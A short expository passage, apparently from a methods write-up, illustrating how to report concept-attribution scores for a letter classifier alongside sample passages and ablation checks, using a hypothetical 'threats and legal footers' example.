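Reporting scores and passages together need not take much space. An entry for the first company might give a mean contribution of 0.5 for "threat" over 1,000 letters, compared with at most 0.05 for random concepts, and an effective number of 227. Of 20 letters drawn in proportion to their contribution, 8 contained a threat and 12 had only the legal footer. Removing the threats changed the label of 6 of the 8, removing the footer changed 3 of the 12, and control edits changed none. The entry, headed "threats and legal footers", would also include two threatening letters and three with footers, with the names changed. After reading it, a manager who had planned to send every high-scoring letter to the security team would know to leave most of them out.
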